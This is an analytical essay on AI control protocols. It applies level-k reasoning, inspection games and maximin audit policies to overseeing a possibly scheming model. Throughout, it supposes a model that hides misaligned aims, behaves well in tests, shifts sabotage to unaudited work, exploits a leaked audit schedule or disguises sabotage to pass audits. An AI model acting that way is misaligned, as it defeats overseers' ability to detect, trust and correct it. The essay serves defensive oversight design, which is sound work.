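# How sophisticated should control protocols assume a monitored model's strategic reasoning to be?

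## Monitoring a possibly deceptive model, and what depth of reasoning means

AI developers increasingly use language models as agents that write and run code, send messages and change files for hours, with nobody watching each step. The people responsible for a model can inspect only part of what it does, so they have to decide which part to inspect, how often, and what to do when something looks wrong. If the model is honest, a poor choice means they miss some mistakes. But a model with hidden aims may behave well wherever it expects an inspection and badly elsewhere, so how well an audit plan works depends on how the model would respond to it. To predict that response, overseers have to assume something about how well the model reasons about them.

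A control protocol is a set of rules for monitoring, auditing and restricting an AI model. The rules should remain effective even if the model works against them. A protocol might require a person to review one code change in twenty, a second model to read every message, and some actions to be approved first. "The overseer" means the people and tools that run the protocol, treated as one player.

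Engineers use the word "control" more broadly. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a set of research priorities that more than 100 participants from 13 countries discussed in May 2026, applies it to monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed. A thermostat does this for a room's temperature, but an AI model, unlike the weather, might adapt to its monitors. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes passive from active loss of control. In the passive kind, people hand over decisions until they can no longer follow them. In the active kind, an AI system behaves in ways that get around or oppose oversight. Control protocols deal with active loss of control.

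A model schemes when it hides its aims from its overseers so that it can pursue them later or unobserved. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, define scheming similarly, as "covert pursuit of misaligned goals while maintaining appearances of alignment". They list it among seven possible indicators of lost control, and they distinguish such theoretical indicators from documented evidence that the behaviour is occurring. A protocol's designer asks what would happen if a particular model schemed, and doesn't have to settle whether it does. Testing the model beforehand is of limited help, because a model that can tell it is in a test may conceal its misalignment there. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* lists evaluations that remain reliable despite this problem as a research priority.

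An overseer could put all its audits on the tasks where harm would be greatest. This works well against a model that ignores audits, but a model that expects the plan would move its misconduct to other tasks. An overseer who expects that move would shift some audits to those tasks, and a model that expects the shift would move its misconduct again. Depth of reasoning is the number of these "I think that you think" steps a player takes before acting, and the situation itself doesn't determine where the steps stop.

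### Best responses and levels

In game theory, a player is anyone whose choice affects the outcome, and a payoff is a number representing how much a player values an outcome. A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what it expects the others to do. That expectation may be wrong, so a player can reason flawlessly and still lose.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012), a survey of how people reason in games, treats it as an equilibrium in beliefs, meaning that the players are rational and have correct beliefs about each other's strategies. Correct beliefs are the more demanding condition. Players can learn them by playing similar games many times, but in an unfamiliar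 game they would have to work them out by reasoning, which the survey argues is often too complex to be plausible. An overseer who puts a new model under a new protocol seems closer to a player in an unfamiliar game.

The level-k model gives up on correct beliefs. It starts from a level-0 anchor, a(0), an action that a player might take without any thought about the others. One rule then generates every higher level, and Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, write it as

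a(k) = BR(a(k−1))

where BR stands for best response. A level-1 player best-responds to the anchor, a level-2 player best-responds to a level-1 player, and so on up. Everyone above level 0 believes that all the others stop exactly one step short of where they themselves stop.

Crawford and colleagues point out that no level-0 players need exist, since the anchor may be only what level-1 players believe about everyone else. The anchor is therefore not a claim that some players don't think, though it is easy to misread as one. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) formally separates what level-0 players do from what higher-level players believe they do, and the two can differ. The choice of anchor matters quite a lot for monitoring. One could anchor a scheming model on "misbehave wherever it gains most, as if there were no audits"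 or on "do the assigned work honestly", and the predictions at level 1 and above can change with the choice.

### The two-thirds game

The standard illustration is a guessing game in which many players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. Nagel (1995) used it in *Unraveling in Guessing Games* to look for steps of reasoning in people's choices. The starting point is 50, which is both the average of random picks and the obvious midpoint.

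A level-1 player expects an average of 50 and guesses two-thirds of it, 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone to guess 33.3 and so guesses 22.2. In general a level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)^k. (This ignores the small effect of a player's own guess on the average. In a group of 15 the exact level-1 answer is about 32.6, and Nagel found no sign that people try to work it out.)

The guesses shrink towards 0, the only Nash equilibrium. Reasoning down from 100 also leads to 0. No average can exceed 100, so no guess above 66.7 makes sense, and if nobody guesses above 66.7, no guess above 44.4 makes sense either, and so on. Because the target is two-thirds of the average, the two lines of reasoning pass through different numbers, which lets an experimenter tell which starting point people use. With a target of one-half, the numbers would be nearly the same (50, 25, 12.5 either way).

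The cognitive hierarchy model changes what players believe about each other. In Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, a level-k player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of the population at level k follows a Poisson distribution,

f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!

where τ (tau) is the average level. The reason for the Poisson form is that each level's share is τ/k times the share of the level below it, so further steps become steadily rarer, as one would expect if working memory limits them. A level-k player knows the relative sizes of the groups below it and ignores the possibility that anyone reasons as far as it does. Its belief that another player is at level h is therefore

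f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)]

Take τ = 1.5, the value that Camerer and colleagues suggest as a default for human players. Level 0 then makes up 22.3% of the population and level 1 makes up 33.5%. A level-2 player sees only those two groups. Rescaled to add up to one, their shares are 40% and 60%. The player expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses 26.7, where the level-k model gave 22.2. Carrying both rules further:

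| Level | Share of population at τ = 1.5 | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 (average) | 50 (average) |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |
| 5 | 1% | 6.6 | 22.5 |

The columns diverge quickly, with level-k guesses falling toward 0 and cognitive hierarchy guesses leveling off near 22.3. If the population really has this mix and plays as the cognitive hierarchy model predicts, the average guess is about 33.5, and two-thirds of that is 22.3. The deepest players in the right-hand column are then almost exactly correct and would gain next to nothing from another step of reasoning. A player who reasons all the way to the equilibrium and picks 0 misses by about 22.

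Crawford and colleagues consider this difference between the models fairly unimportant for people, because few people reason beyond level 3. I am less sure that it is unimportant for machines.

A level-10 player guesses 0.9 under one rule and 22.3 under the other, so an overseer who assumes that a model reasons deeply must also specify what the model believes about everyone else.

Both models assume that players above level 0 pick their best response without error. Quantal response relaxes this. A player chooses each action s with probability

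P(s) = exp(λ × u(s)) / sum of exp(λ × u(s′)) over all actions s′

where u(s) is the payoff the player expects from s. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, and λ (lambda) measures how exact the player is. At λ = 0 the player picks at random, and as λ grows the choice approaches a strict best response. With two actions whose payoffs differ by 1, the better action has a probability of 73% at λ = 1, 95% at λ = 3 and 99.995% at λ = 10. Noise of this kind can sit on top of any level. In a quantal response *equilibrium* every player also anticipates everyone else's noise correctly, which Crawford and colleagues consider even harder to reach by thought than a Nash equilibrium.

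### Policies fixed in advance

Players in the two-thirds guessing game move at the same time, but an overseer usually sets its audit policy before the model acts, and the model may find out what the policy is. Game theorists call this a commitment game, or Stackelberg game. The defender chooses a policy expecting the attacker to observe it and choose its best response. The defender can commit to auditing tasks at random with a fixed probability, so that an attacker who knows one task in ten gets an audit still doesn't know which one.

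To find a maximin policy, the overseer works out the most damage an opponent could do against each available policy, then picks the policy for which that damage is smallest. In the commitment calculation, by contrast, the attacker pursues its own payoff and won't lower that payoff to hurt the defender. The two calculations agree when one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss.

A policy's exploitability is how much more it can lose to its most damaging opponent than the maximin policy can. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, the maximin policy plays each move a third of the time and averages 0 against any opponent. If the opponent seems to favor rock, a player could always play paper. That earns 1 per round against rock but loses 1 per round if the opponent switches to scissors, so its exploitability is 1. Playing paper half the time and rock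 and scissors a quarter each earns an average of 0.25 per round against rock and loses at most 0.25 on average, so its exploitability is 0.25.

People often confuse assuming a deeper opponent with assuming the worst one, but these differ, as the same game shows. If level 0 plays rock, level 1 plays paper, level 2 plays scissors and level 3 plays rock again. An overseer who credits a level-0 opponent with one extra step as a precaution expects paper, plays scissors, and loses to rock. The assumption of greater depth is a specific forecast, which can be wrong. To plan for the worst opponent, the overseer would have to choose a policy that holds up against any move.

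### Capacity, belief and knowledge

"How deep does the model reason?" combines three questions: how many steps of reasoning the model can take, how many it thinks are worth taking against this opponent, and what it already knows about the opponent's policy.

*Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2016) distinguishes the first two. In one of its games, two players each name a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player who names exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of at least 20 tokens, and if both name the same number, each gets 10 extra. The natural starting point is 20, so one step of reasoning leads to 19, two steps to 18 and three to 17. But a player who has worked out all three steps should name 17 only if it expects the opponent to name 18. If it thinks the opponent took a single step and will name 19, its best response is 18, and an observer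 who infers the number of steps from that answer will count one too few.

Capacity can also vary in Alaoui and Penta's model. Players act as if they weigh the value of one more step of reasoning against the mental effort it takes, and they stop when the effort outweighs the value. Raising the stakes can therefore deepen their reasoning. A player uses all the steps it has taken against an opponent who seems more sophisticated, but fewer against one who seems less sophisticated. For this reason, Alaoui and Penta warn against treating choices in isolated games as measures of ability. Crawford and colleagues suspect that people stop at low levels mainly because they expect others to, though they call the evidence inconclusive.

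Choices alone often don't show which explanation is right. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) describes a subject who chose always to defect. That choice is a best response to a level-1 player's beliefs and also to a level-2 player's, so the experimenters could classify the subject as level 2 only because they had asked what the subject expected others to do. Another subject made the same choice but held beliefs that fitted neither level. Asking worked in that experiment because the subjects had no particular reason to lie, whereas a scheming model would have a reason.

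In some games, players who reason to different depths act the same way. Zhang and Sarkar analyse a negotiation in which two players claim shares of a pool of items and get nothing if their claims overlap. If a level-0 player claims some bundle, a level-1 player claims everything else, and a level-2 player does best by claiming the original bundle. An observer therefore can't tell levels 0 and 2 apart by their claims. A game can measure depth only over a range in which every level leads to a different action.

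A model that knows the audit policy may not need deep strategic reasoning to respond to it well. In the two-thirds game, a player who is told that the average will be 33.5 can find the winning number with one multiplication. Similarly, a model that has read the audit policy has to find a best response to it, but can skip the chain of guesses about what the overseer expects. A model that doesn't know the policy must infer it from past audits or from its beliefs about the overseer, and may do this badly even if it can follow a long chain of reasoning. The language models that Zhang and Sarkar tested were much more accurate when told an opponent's depth than when they had to infer it from 30 past moves. Keeping the policy secret can therefore make a model less dangerous without reducing its capability, but a leak can immediately remove that protection.

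An overseer rarely knows all of this about a model, and there are three main positions on what it should assume instead. Under a worst-case assumption, the overseer plans for the most damaging opponent in a stated set. Under a calibrated assumption, it plans for a probability distribution over opponents, fitted to evidence about how models reason. With a bounded-loss policy, it acts on such an estimate but caps what it can lose if the estimate is wrong, much as the rock-paper-scissors player does by playing paper only half the time.

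## How the assumed depth changes the best audit policy: a worked example

Take an overseer with two kinds of work to watch, A and B, and enough staff to audit only one of them. The model will sabotage one of the two. If the audit misses the sabotage, the overseer loses 3 in A or 1 in B. If the audit catches it, the overseer loses nothing. A might be changes to a payment system and B changes to internal documentation, though only the numbers matter here. The overseer's losses are:

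| | Model sabotages A | Model sabotages B |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer audits A | 0 | 1 |
| Overseer audits B | 3 | 0 |

Assume for now that the model wants to do as much damage as it can, so its gain is exactly the overseer's loss.

This is a small inspection game, a type of model from arms control. Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962) considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items, such as products from an assembly line under a limit on military production, or seismic events under a nuclear test ban. Ordinary sampling theory didn't fit because the other side could tamper with what the inspector was sampling from. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes a second phase of this work built around the Non-Proliferation Treaty and a third around agreements on missiles, conventional forces and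 chemical weapons. Economists have since used the same models for auditing and insurance. *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2023) traces the older puzzle of outguessing an opponent to Morgenstern, who wrote in 1928 about Sherlock Holmes leaving for Dover with Moriarty in pursuit.

### Predicting a deeper model

A naive model ignores the audits and sabotages A, where it can do the most damage. An overseer who expects this will audit A and lose nothing. A model that reasons one step further expects the audit of A and sabotages B instead. An overseer who correctly predicts this will audit B and again lose nothing.

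But if the model is naive, the overseer has left A unaudited and loses 3. An overseer who audits A when the model has thought one step further loses only 1. So assuming more sophistication risks three times the loss, even though it may seem like the careful choice.

Another round of reasoning changes the answer, because a model that expects an audit of B goes back to sabotaging A. The predictions alternate forever because in every cell of the table one side would do better by switching. They also depend on the anchor. If the model starts by believing that the overseer picks A or B by a coin toss, it expects an average payoff of 1.5 from sabotaging A and 0.5 from sabotaging B, so a model that takes one step from this anchor still chooses A.

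Experiments in other games show a milder version of the same problem. *K-Level Reasoning* (2024) had language models play a game of guessing 0.8 of the average, with prompts that made them reason to a set depth about their opponents. Against opponents who answered directly, players prompted to go one level deeper won 82% of the time, and players prompted to go two levels deeper won 77%. That drop is small, and there was none in an auction game in the same experiment. Against opponents who were themselves one level deeper, the extra level raised the win rate from 52% to 60%, so its benefit seems to have depended on the opponent's depth.

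*R2-B2* (2020) tested an algorithm that reasons recursively about its opponent. Level 1 did best against a level-0 opponent. Levels 2 and 3 did worse than level 1 but better than level 0, possibly because deeper reasoning helped the algorithm discard actions that were poor whatever the opponent did. The audit game has no such actions, because auditing A and auditing B are each right against one of the model's choices and wrong against the other. Deeper reasoning therefore has no similar benefit to offset a wrong forecast.

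### The maximin policy

The overseer can avoid forecasting altogether by choosing at random. Let p be the probability of auditing A. If the model sabotages A, the audit misses it with probability 1 − p, for an average loss of 3(1 − p). If the model sabotages B, the average loss is p. Raising p lowers the first loss and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

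3(1 − p) = p, so p = 3/4

The maximin policy therefore audits A three-quarters of the time and B one-quarter of the time, and loses 0.75 on average wherever the model attacks. Always auditing A can lose 1, which gives it an exploitability of 0.25, while always auditing B can lose 3, for an exploitability of 2.25.

In exchange for this protection, the overseer gives up any benefit from an opponent's mistakes. Suppose tests show that a model that doesn't know the audit policy makes 80% of its attempts on A and 20% on B. "Always audit A" then misses only the attempts on B and loses 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 on average, while the maximin policy still loses 0.75.

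Now suppose the model knows that the overseer always audits A. It sabotages B every time, and the loss is 1. If w is the probability that the model knows the policy and responds to it, "always audit A" has an average loss of

0.2 × (1 − w) + 1 × w = 0.2 + 0.8w

This equals 0.75 when w = 0.55/0.8, or about 0.69. Below that probability, always auditing A is better on average. At w = 0.5, for example, its average loss is 0.6. The threshold is high because always auditing A loses 0.55 less against a model that doesn't know the policy, and only 0.25 more against one that does.

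Auditing A 90% of the time, for example, doesn't give a lower average loss than the better of these two policies, because the average loss changes linearly between them. An overseer might still choose a policy in between to limit the damage from misjudging w.

### Knowledge instead of depth

A model that knows the policy is "always audit A" only has to compare a gain of 0 from sabotaging A with a gain of 1 from sabotaging B. It doesn't need to know what the overseer wants. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) make this point about attackers on airports and flights in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*. An attacker who has observed the defender's randomized policy can choose its best response without knowing the defender's payoffs, but without that observation it needs to know them to play an equilibrium strategy. In the audit game, if the policy "always audit A" leaks, a shallow reasoner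 does as much damage as any opponent could.

The estimate of w may therefore be far too low even if the test of the model's depth is accurate, for example when the audit schedule is stored in a folder the model can read.

The value of secrecy depends on the policy. A leak raises the average loss from 0.2 to 1 for "always audit A" but leaves it at 0.75 for the maximin policy, under which the model gains the same amount from either kind of work. There are separate arguments for assuming that the model knows the policy, and an overseer who assumes this has no reason in this game to prefer any other policy to maximin.

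The outcome of each random draw still has to stay hidden. If the model could see which kind of work the overseer had picked that day, it would sabotage the other. Under the maximin policy, three-quarters of the time it would then do damage of 1, and the rest of the time 3, averaging 1.5, twice the supposed maximum. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), the inspector uses a "roulette wheel" whose probabilities the inspected party can verify but whose result it doesn't learn before acting.

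### Changing the stakes

Now let undetected sabotage in B cost 2.9, almost as much as in A. Equalizing the two losses gives 3(1 − p) = 2.9p, so the overseer audits A about 51% of the time and loses about 1.47. "Always audit A" loses 0.2 × 2.9 = 0.58 if the model doesn't know the policy, and 2.9 if it does. The break-even probability falls to about 0.39:

| Cost of undetected sabotage in B | Maximin share of audits on A | Maximin loss | "Always audit A", model doesn't know | "Always audit A", model knows | Break-even w |
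|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0.75 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 60% | 1.20 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 2.9 | 51% | 1.47 | 0.58 | 2.90 | 0.39 |

The model is the same in every row. An overseer who puts the chance of a knowing model at 50% should always audit A in the first row and use the maximin policy in the last. So two teams could deploy the same model, agree on all the evidence about its reasoning, and still be right to assume different opponents.

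The break-even probability also depends on evidence about the model. With B's cost back at 1, it rises from 0.69 to 0.72 if a model that doesn't know the policy makes 90% of its attempts on A instead of 80%, and falls to 0.58 if the model makes 60% of them on A.

In practice, the payoffs are estimates. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose using such games to divide limited reviewers among fields such as coding, where errors may be frequent but minor, and medicine, where they may be rarer but much more harmful. They see a central difficulty in setting payoffs so that the allocation reflects rare disasters as well as the average error.

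The model's aims may also differ from the overseer's losses. Suppose the model values sabotage in A and B equally and knows the policy, so it chooses whichever is audited less. With 51% of audits on A, it chooses B, and the overseer loses 0.51 on average (with a loss of 1 for missed sabotage in B), well below the maximin loss of 0.75. But if the model values A just 10% more than B, it switches to A and the loss jumps to 3 × 0.49 = 1.47. A wrong guess about what the model wants can therefore be as harmful as a wrong guess about how it reasons. Korzhyk and colleagues note that defenders generally don't know an attacker's payoffs exactly.

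### Repetition, deterrence and false alarms

The game above is played once, but real monitoring goes on for months. A model that can observe past audits may learn the policy without any leak, so w might grow over time. An overseer with a fixed budget may also run out of audits. In one of von Stengel's examples, an inspector has a single inspection for two periods, and the inspected party can see when it happens. That party gains 1 if it violates successfully and loses 1 if it is caught. The inspector should inspect in the first period with probability one-third and otherwise save the inspection for the second, because after an early inspection the inspected party can violate freely.

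The case for deeper reasoning is also stronger when the game is repeated, because a player can check its forecasts and correct them. *The Social Bayesian Brain*, an experiment on how people learn about opponents, used repeated hide-and-seek partly because players are expected to do better in that game the more sophisticated their reasoning about the other player's mind. Hide-and-seek is similar to the audit game, so this result is a reason not to conclude from the one-shot example that depth is useless.

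The example also has no honest option. That is a large omission, because inspectors generally treat deterrence as the main purpose of verification, according to *Timely inspection and deterrence*. Suppose the model can do honest work, for a gain of 0, and that detection costs it 2 in its own terms, perhaps because it loses access it wanted to keep. If the overseer audits A 65% of the time, the model's average gain from sabotage is

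in A: 3 × 0.35 − 2 × 0.65 = −0.25

in B: 1 × 0.65 − 2 × 0.35 = −0.05

Honest work is now the model's best response, and the overseer loses nothing. Any share of audits on A between 60% and 67% has this effect. Deterrence works only if the model believes that audits are this likely, so the overseer may want to announce the policy instead of keeping it secret. The overseer also has to defend the empirical assumption that a scheming model would regard detection as a loss of 2, or as any loss at all.

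False alarms make deterrence harder because they punish honest work. If audits wrongly accuse honest work one time in ten, and the model loses the same 2 when accused, an honest model loses 0.2 on average. When 65% of audits go to A, the model loses only 0.18 on average by sabotaging B, so deterrence fails. The overseer can restore it, but the range of audit shares on A that works narrows to about 63–64%. Missed detections also increase the overseer's losses. In the original game without an honest option, if an audit catches sabotage only 80% of the time, the maximin policy puts 87.5% of audits on A and the overseer loses 0.9 instead of 0.75. These calculations are easy with two kinds of work, but *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) lists noisy or partial verification among the open problems for its more general audit policies.

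Deterrence depends on the overseer's commitment too. Once the model behaves honestly, audits find nothing and cost money, so an overseer who can change course is tempted to cut them. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyse this situation with one AI model that does the work and another that decides whether to check it. In their basic game the equilibrium audit rate is

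(gain from misbehaving) / (difference in reward between passing and failing an audit)

With a gain of 1 and a difference of 4, the auditor checks 25% of the work. Doubling the difference to 8 halves the rate to 12.5%. The rate of misbehaviour doesn't change, because it depends only on the auditor's payoffs. Game theorists call this the paradox of penalties. An overseer that can commit to an audit rate avoids it. In von Stengel's version with a publicly committed inspector, the other side obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. In the laboratory experiments that Agarwal and colleagues cite, heavier punishments reduced inspections, as expected in theory, but also deterred offenders more than the equilibrium formula predicts.

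## The case for assuming the strongest opponent

In the audit game, an overseer who is sure the model knows the policy can do no better than the maximin policy. People who favour a worst-case assumption think real overseers should usually plan as if the model knows their policy.

The argument for assuming the strongest opponent has four premises. First, the overseer fixes its policy before the model acts, and the model may find out what that policy is. Second, nobody knows exactly how capable the model is, and later models will probably be more capable. Third, some losses are permanent (nobody can recall a leaked copy of a model), so the overseer may get no chance to learn from a mistake. Fourth, a maximin policy guarantees that average loss stays at or below a known figure against every opponent the overseer planned for, whatever that opponent believes. If all this is right, the overseer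 doesn't need to measure how deeply the model reasons, and would be unwise to rely on such a measurement.

### From ciphers to AI models

The first premise comes from cryptography. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. The second requires a system to stay secure even if an enemy steals all of it, because security rests on the key, which users can easily change. Petitcolas (2023) generalizes this in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, arguing that any secret is a potential point of failure, so designers should keep secrets few and easy to replace. The method can stay secret, but as Petitcolas notes elsewhere, designers have to treat it as public while they create it.

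In an audit policy, the random draw serves the same purpose as a cryptographic key. It has to stay secret even if the audit probabilities are known, and a new one takes almost no effort to generate.

Shannon (1949), in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, also assumed that the enemy knows the system, at first only to make the mathematics manageable. He expected the objection that real enemies often don't know it, and gave two answers. First, uncertainty about the system can count as part of the key. If the enemy can't tell which of three ciphers is in use, the analyst gives each a probability and treats the choice as another random draw. An overseer with three secret audit schedules could do the same. Second, he called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because a system's users must expect the enemy to discover how it works eventually.

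Abraham Wald came to the maximin rule from statistics, where it is usually called minimax because statisticians count losses. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli 2011) traces it to a 1939 paper in which Wald proposed choosing the procedure whose largest expected loss is smallest. Wald later described the statistician as playing a game against Nature. He admitted that Nature hardly wants to maximize the statistician's losses, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if it did, since the statistician doesn't know what Nature has chosen. He defended the rule only for cases where prior probabilities don't exist or are unknown.

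A scheming model fits the role of opponent in Wald's game better than Nature does, because it chooses its actions with the overseer in mind. But an overseer with test results isn't completely ignorant, so Wald's condition may not hold. Wald also showed that, under fairly general conditions, a minimax solution is the best choice for *some* set of prior probabilities. In the audit game, the maximin policy is a best response to the belief that the model sabotages A a quarter of the time and B otherwise. An overseer who adopts this policy to avoid forecasting is therefore acting as if they held that very pessimistic forecast.

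The statistician Leonard Savage offered a different defence, which Giocoli also describes. A single person can always assign probabilities to the unknown, but a group that has to act together may not agree on them. Engineers, managers and outside reviewers who oversee a model together could easily disagree in this way.

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris distinguished six reasons for making pessimistic assumptions. The one most relevant to monitoring is that something is optimizing against you. If ten people check an unaligned AI's proposals for hidden traps, the AI will probably find one that they miss. This is true even if only a tiny share of possible actions would be disastrous, because the AI is looking for those actions.

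Shlegeris doesn't extend this to training, because the training process isn't designed to produce a schemer. The risk there depends on how common schemers are among the models it might produce. An overseer can accept both points by estimating the probability that a model schemes and assuming the worst only about what a scheming model would do.

Another of the six reasons is generality. Cryptographers design for an eavesdropper on every message, though they don't believe that someone is always listening. If they succeed, the method also works in easier cases, and if they fail, they learn that they need another way to keep eavesdroppers out. An overseer can likewise design for a brilliant schemer without believing that the monitored model is one. Shlegeris credits Mary Phuong with the distinction between believing that things will go badly and choosing to work on the cases where they do.

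### Three assumptions with one name

"Worst case" can mean the deepest reasoner, a perfectly rational attacker or the most damaging behaviour, and only assuming the last gives the maximin guarantee. Assuming the deepest reasoner amounts to predicting what the model will do, and in the audit game that prediction alternates between A and B as the assumed depth increases. A perfectly rational attacker chooses whatever best serves its own goals, which isn't always what harms the overseer most.

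Suppose an audit lowers the overseer's payoff by 1 and always catches sabotage before it does harm. Unaudited sabotage lowers the overseer's payoff by 10. The model gains 1 if its sabotage succeeds, loses 1 if the audit catches it, and gets 0 for honest work.

| | Model works honestly | Model sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer audits | Overseer loses 1, model gets 0 | Overseer loses 1, model gets −1 |
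| Overseer doesn't audit | Overseer loses 0, model gets 0 | Overseer loses 10, model gets 1 |

If the overseer audits a share p of tasks, the model's average gain from sabotage is

(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

This is negative when p is above one-half, so a perfectly rational model that knows the policy will work honestly if the overseer audits 51% of tasks. The average auditing cost is then 0.51 per task, about half the cost of auditing everything.

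But at 51%, sabotage is a mistake that costs the model only 0.02 on average, and a clumsy model could easily make it. Quantal response, with its precision parameter λ, gives an idea of how often. These are the overseer's average losses per task:

| Share of tasks audited | Perfectly rational model | Slightly clumsy model (λ = 10) | Clumsier model (λ = 3) | Model that always sabotages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
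| 51% | 0.51 | 2.72 | 2.89 | 5.41 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 1.08 | 2.02 | 4.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.77 | 1.21 | 3.25 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The 51% policy has the lowest loss of the four policies against a perfectly rational model, but its loss is more than five times as large against the clumsier model. Auditing everything is the maximin policy and the only one in the table with the same loss against all four models.

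This fragility is common in commitment games. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove that if the attacker's payoffs are fixed and the defender's are drawn at random from any continuous distribution, then with probability one the defender's best policy is either a single fixed action or an unstable mixture. A mixture is unstable if the attacker has another response that is just as good for itself but leaves the defender worse off. In the example, the instability is at exactly 50%, where the model is indifferent. Theorists usually assume that an indifferent attacker does what the defender prefers, which would give a loss of 0.5, but the loss is 5.5 if the model sabotages instead.

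Bulinski and colleagues note that this instability can't arise in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as the audit game between A and B. Theory and experiments with human attackers both count against the idea that planning for a perfectly rational attacker is always the cautious choice, though an overseer who has only studied zero-sum examples might conclude that it is.

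### How much the premises support

The first premise seems strongest for long deployments. Shannon's argument was about what enemies eventually learn, whereas a model given a two-hour task may finish before it learns much about the audits. An overseer who notices a leak can also change the audit policy. But the overseer may not notice, and a model that has discovered the policy has little reason to reveal that it has.

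Even a model that knows the policy may have trouble exploiting it. Davis, Burch and Bowling (2014), in *Using Response Functions to Measure Strategy Strength*, make this point about poker programs. Exploitability measures how much a strategy loses to the most damaging response, regardless of how hard that response is to find. A strategy that loses heavily whenever the opponent makes a certain opening move can therefore be just as exploitable as one that loses the same amount only to a single elaborate plan.

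The poker results that Davis and colleagues cite suggest that a strategy's exploitability is only weakly related to how it ranks against other strategies. In a pool of strategies for a six-card toy version of poker, the correlation between exploitability and ranking was only 0.15 when strategies were ranked by total winnings, and 0.30 when the worst strategy was dropped each round. The winner of the limit Texas hold'em event at a 2010 computer poker competition was more exploitable than three of the programs it beat. Computing a best response for that game took 76 days of processor time, and Davis and colleagues call the computation hopeless for a much larger version of poker.

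This evidence is weaker for monitoring than it looks, because those rankings came from play against a pool of programs, most of which presumably weren't built to exploit one particular opponent. A scheming model that has read the audit policy faces only one overseer. It would find its best response immediately in a game as small as the ones above, but finding the best response could be much harder with millions of possible code changes and several monitors.

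The second premise, that ability is uncertain and rising, is a good reason not to treat test results as an upper limit. Alaoui and Penta's number game showed that players can take more steps of reasoning than their choices reveal, and a result for one version of a model may not apply to the next. The overseer should therefore plan for more ability than it has measured, though the premise doesn't establish how much more. Assuming perfect rationality can be the wrong way to do this. In the table above, losses under the 51% policy fall as the model becomes more precise, so an overseer who assumed perfect rationality would have chosen that policy, which is the most vulnerable to imprecise models.

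What large losses do is raise the standard of evidence for any estimate. In the example, let unaudited sabotage cost D instead of 10, and suppose the model sabotages a share r of tasks even though it loses by doing so. Auditing 51% of tasks is then cheaper than auditing everything only if

0.51 + 0.49 × D × r < 1, so r < 1/D

With D = 10, the overseer needs to know that r is below 10%. If test tasks are independent, 29 in a row without sabotage establish this with 95% confidence. With D = 1,000, r has to be below 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 clean tests. These tests are informative only if the model behaves in them as it does in deployment, and a scheming model may not. For the largest losses, the overseer would need a more precise estimate than any feasible test could provide. If the loss is also permanent, the overseer can't correct the estimate after the first failure. This seems to be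 the best argument for the worst-case position, but it applies only where the stakes are that high.

Security expert Bruce Schneier opposes worst-case thinking more generally. In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010), an essay about terrorism, he describes it as imagining the worst outcome and then treating it as certain, and objects that this is "only half of the cost-benefit equation". The objection applies only partly to a maximin calculation, which includes the cost of precautions (here 1 per audit) but ignores how likely the worst outcome is. The calculation therefore leads to auditing everything even if 999 models in 1,000 would never sabotage anything.

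The fourth premise, the guarantee, is a mathematical fact about the table. It limits the average loss, so the loss on a single day can still exceed that limit. It also depends on the payoffs and the list of actions, so if the model finds a third kind of sabotage that the overseer didn't think of, the guarantee doesn't cover it.

### An opponent without limits

So far the audits have caught all the sabotage they looked at. An opponent with unlimited ability could presumably disguise its sabotage well enough to pass any audit. Let c be the probability that an audit catches sabotage, and suppose that using the model is worth 3 per task to the overseer. If the overseer audits everything and the model always sabotages, the average loss is

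1 + 10 × (1 − c)

With c = 0 this is 11, far more than the model is worth, and doing fewer audits saves only their cost. The maximin choice is not to deploy the model. That may sometimes be the right decision, but an assumption that leads to the same decision for every model and protocol can't help choose between protocols.

Deployment passes the worst-case test only if the loss is below 3, which requires c to be above 80%. The overseer therefore has to judge whether the most capable model it is planning for could get more than a fifth of its sabotage past the audits. The worst-case assumption was supposed to make such empirical questions about ability unnecessary.

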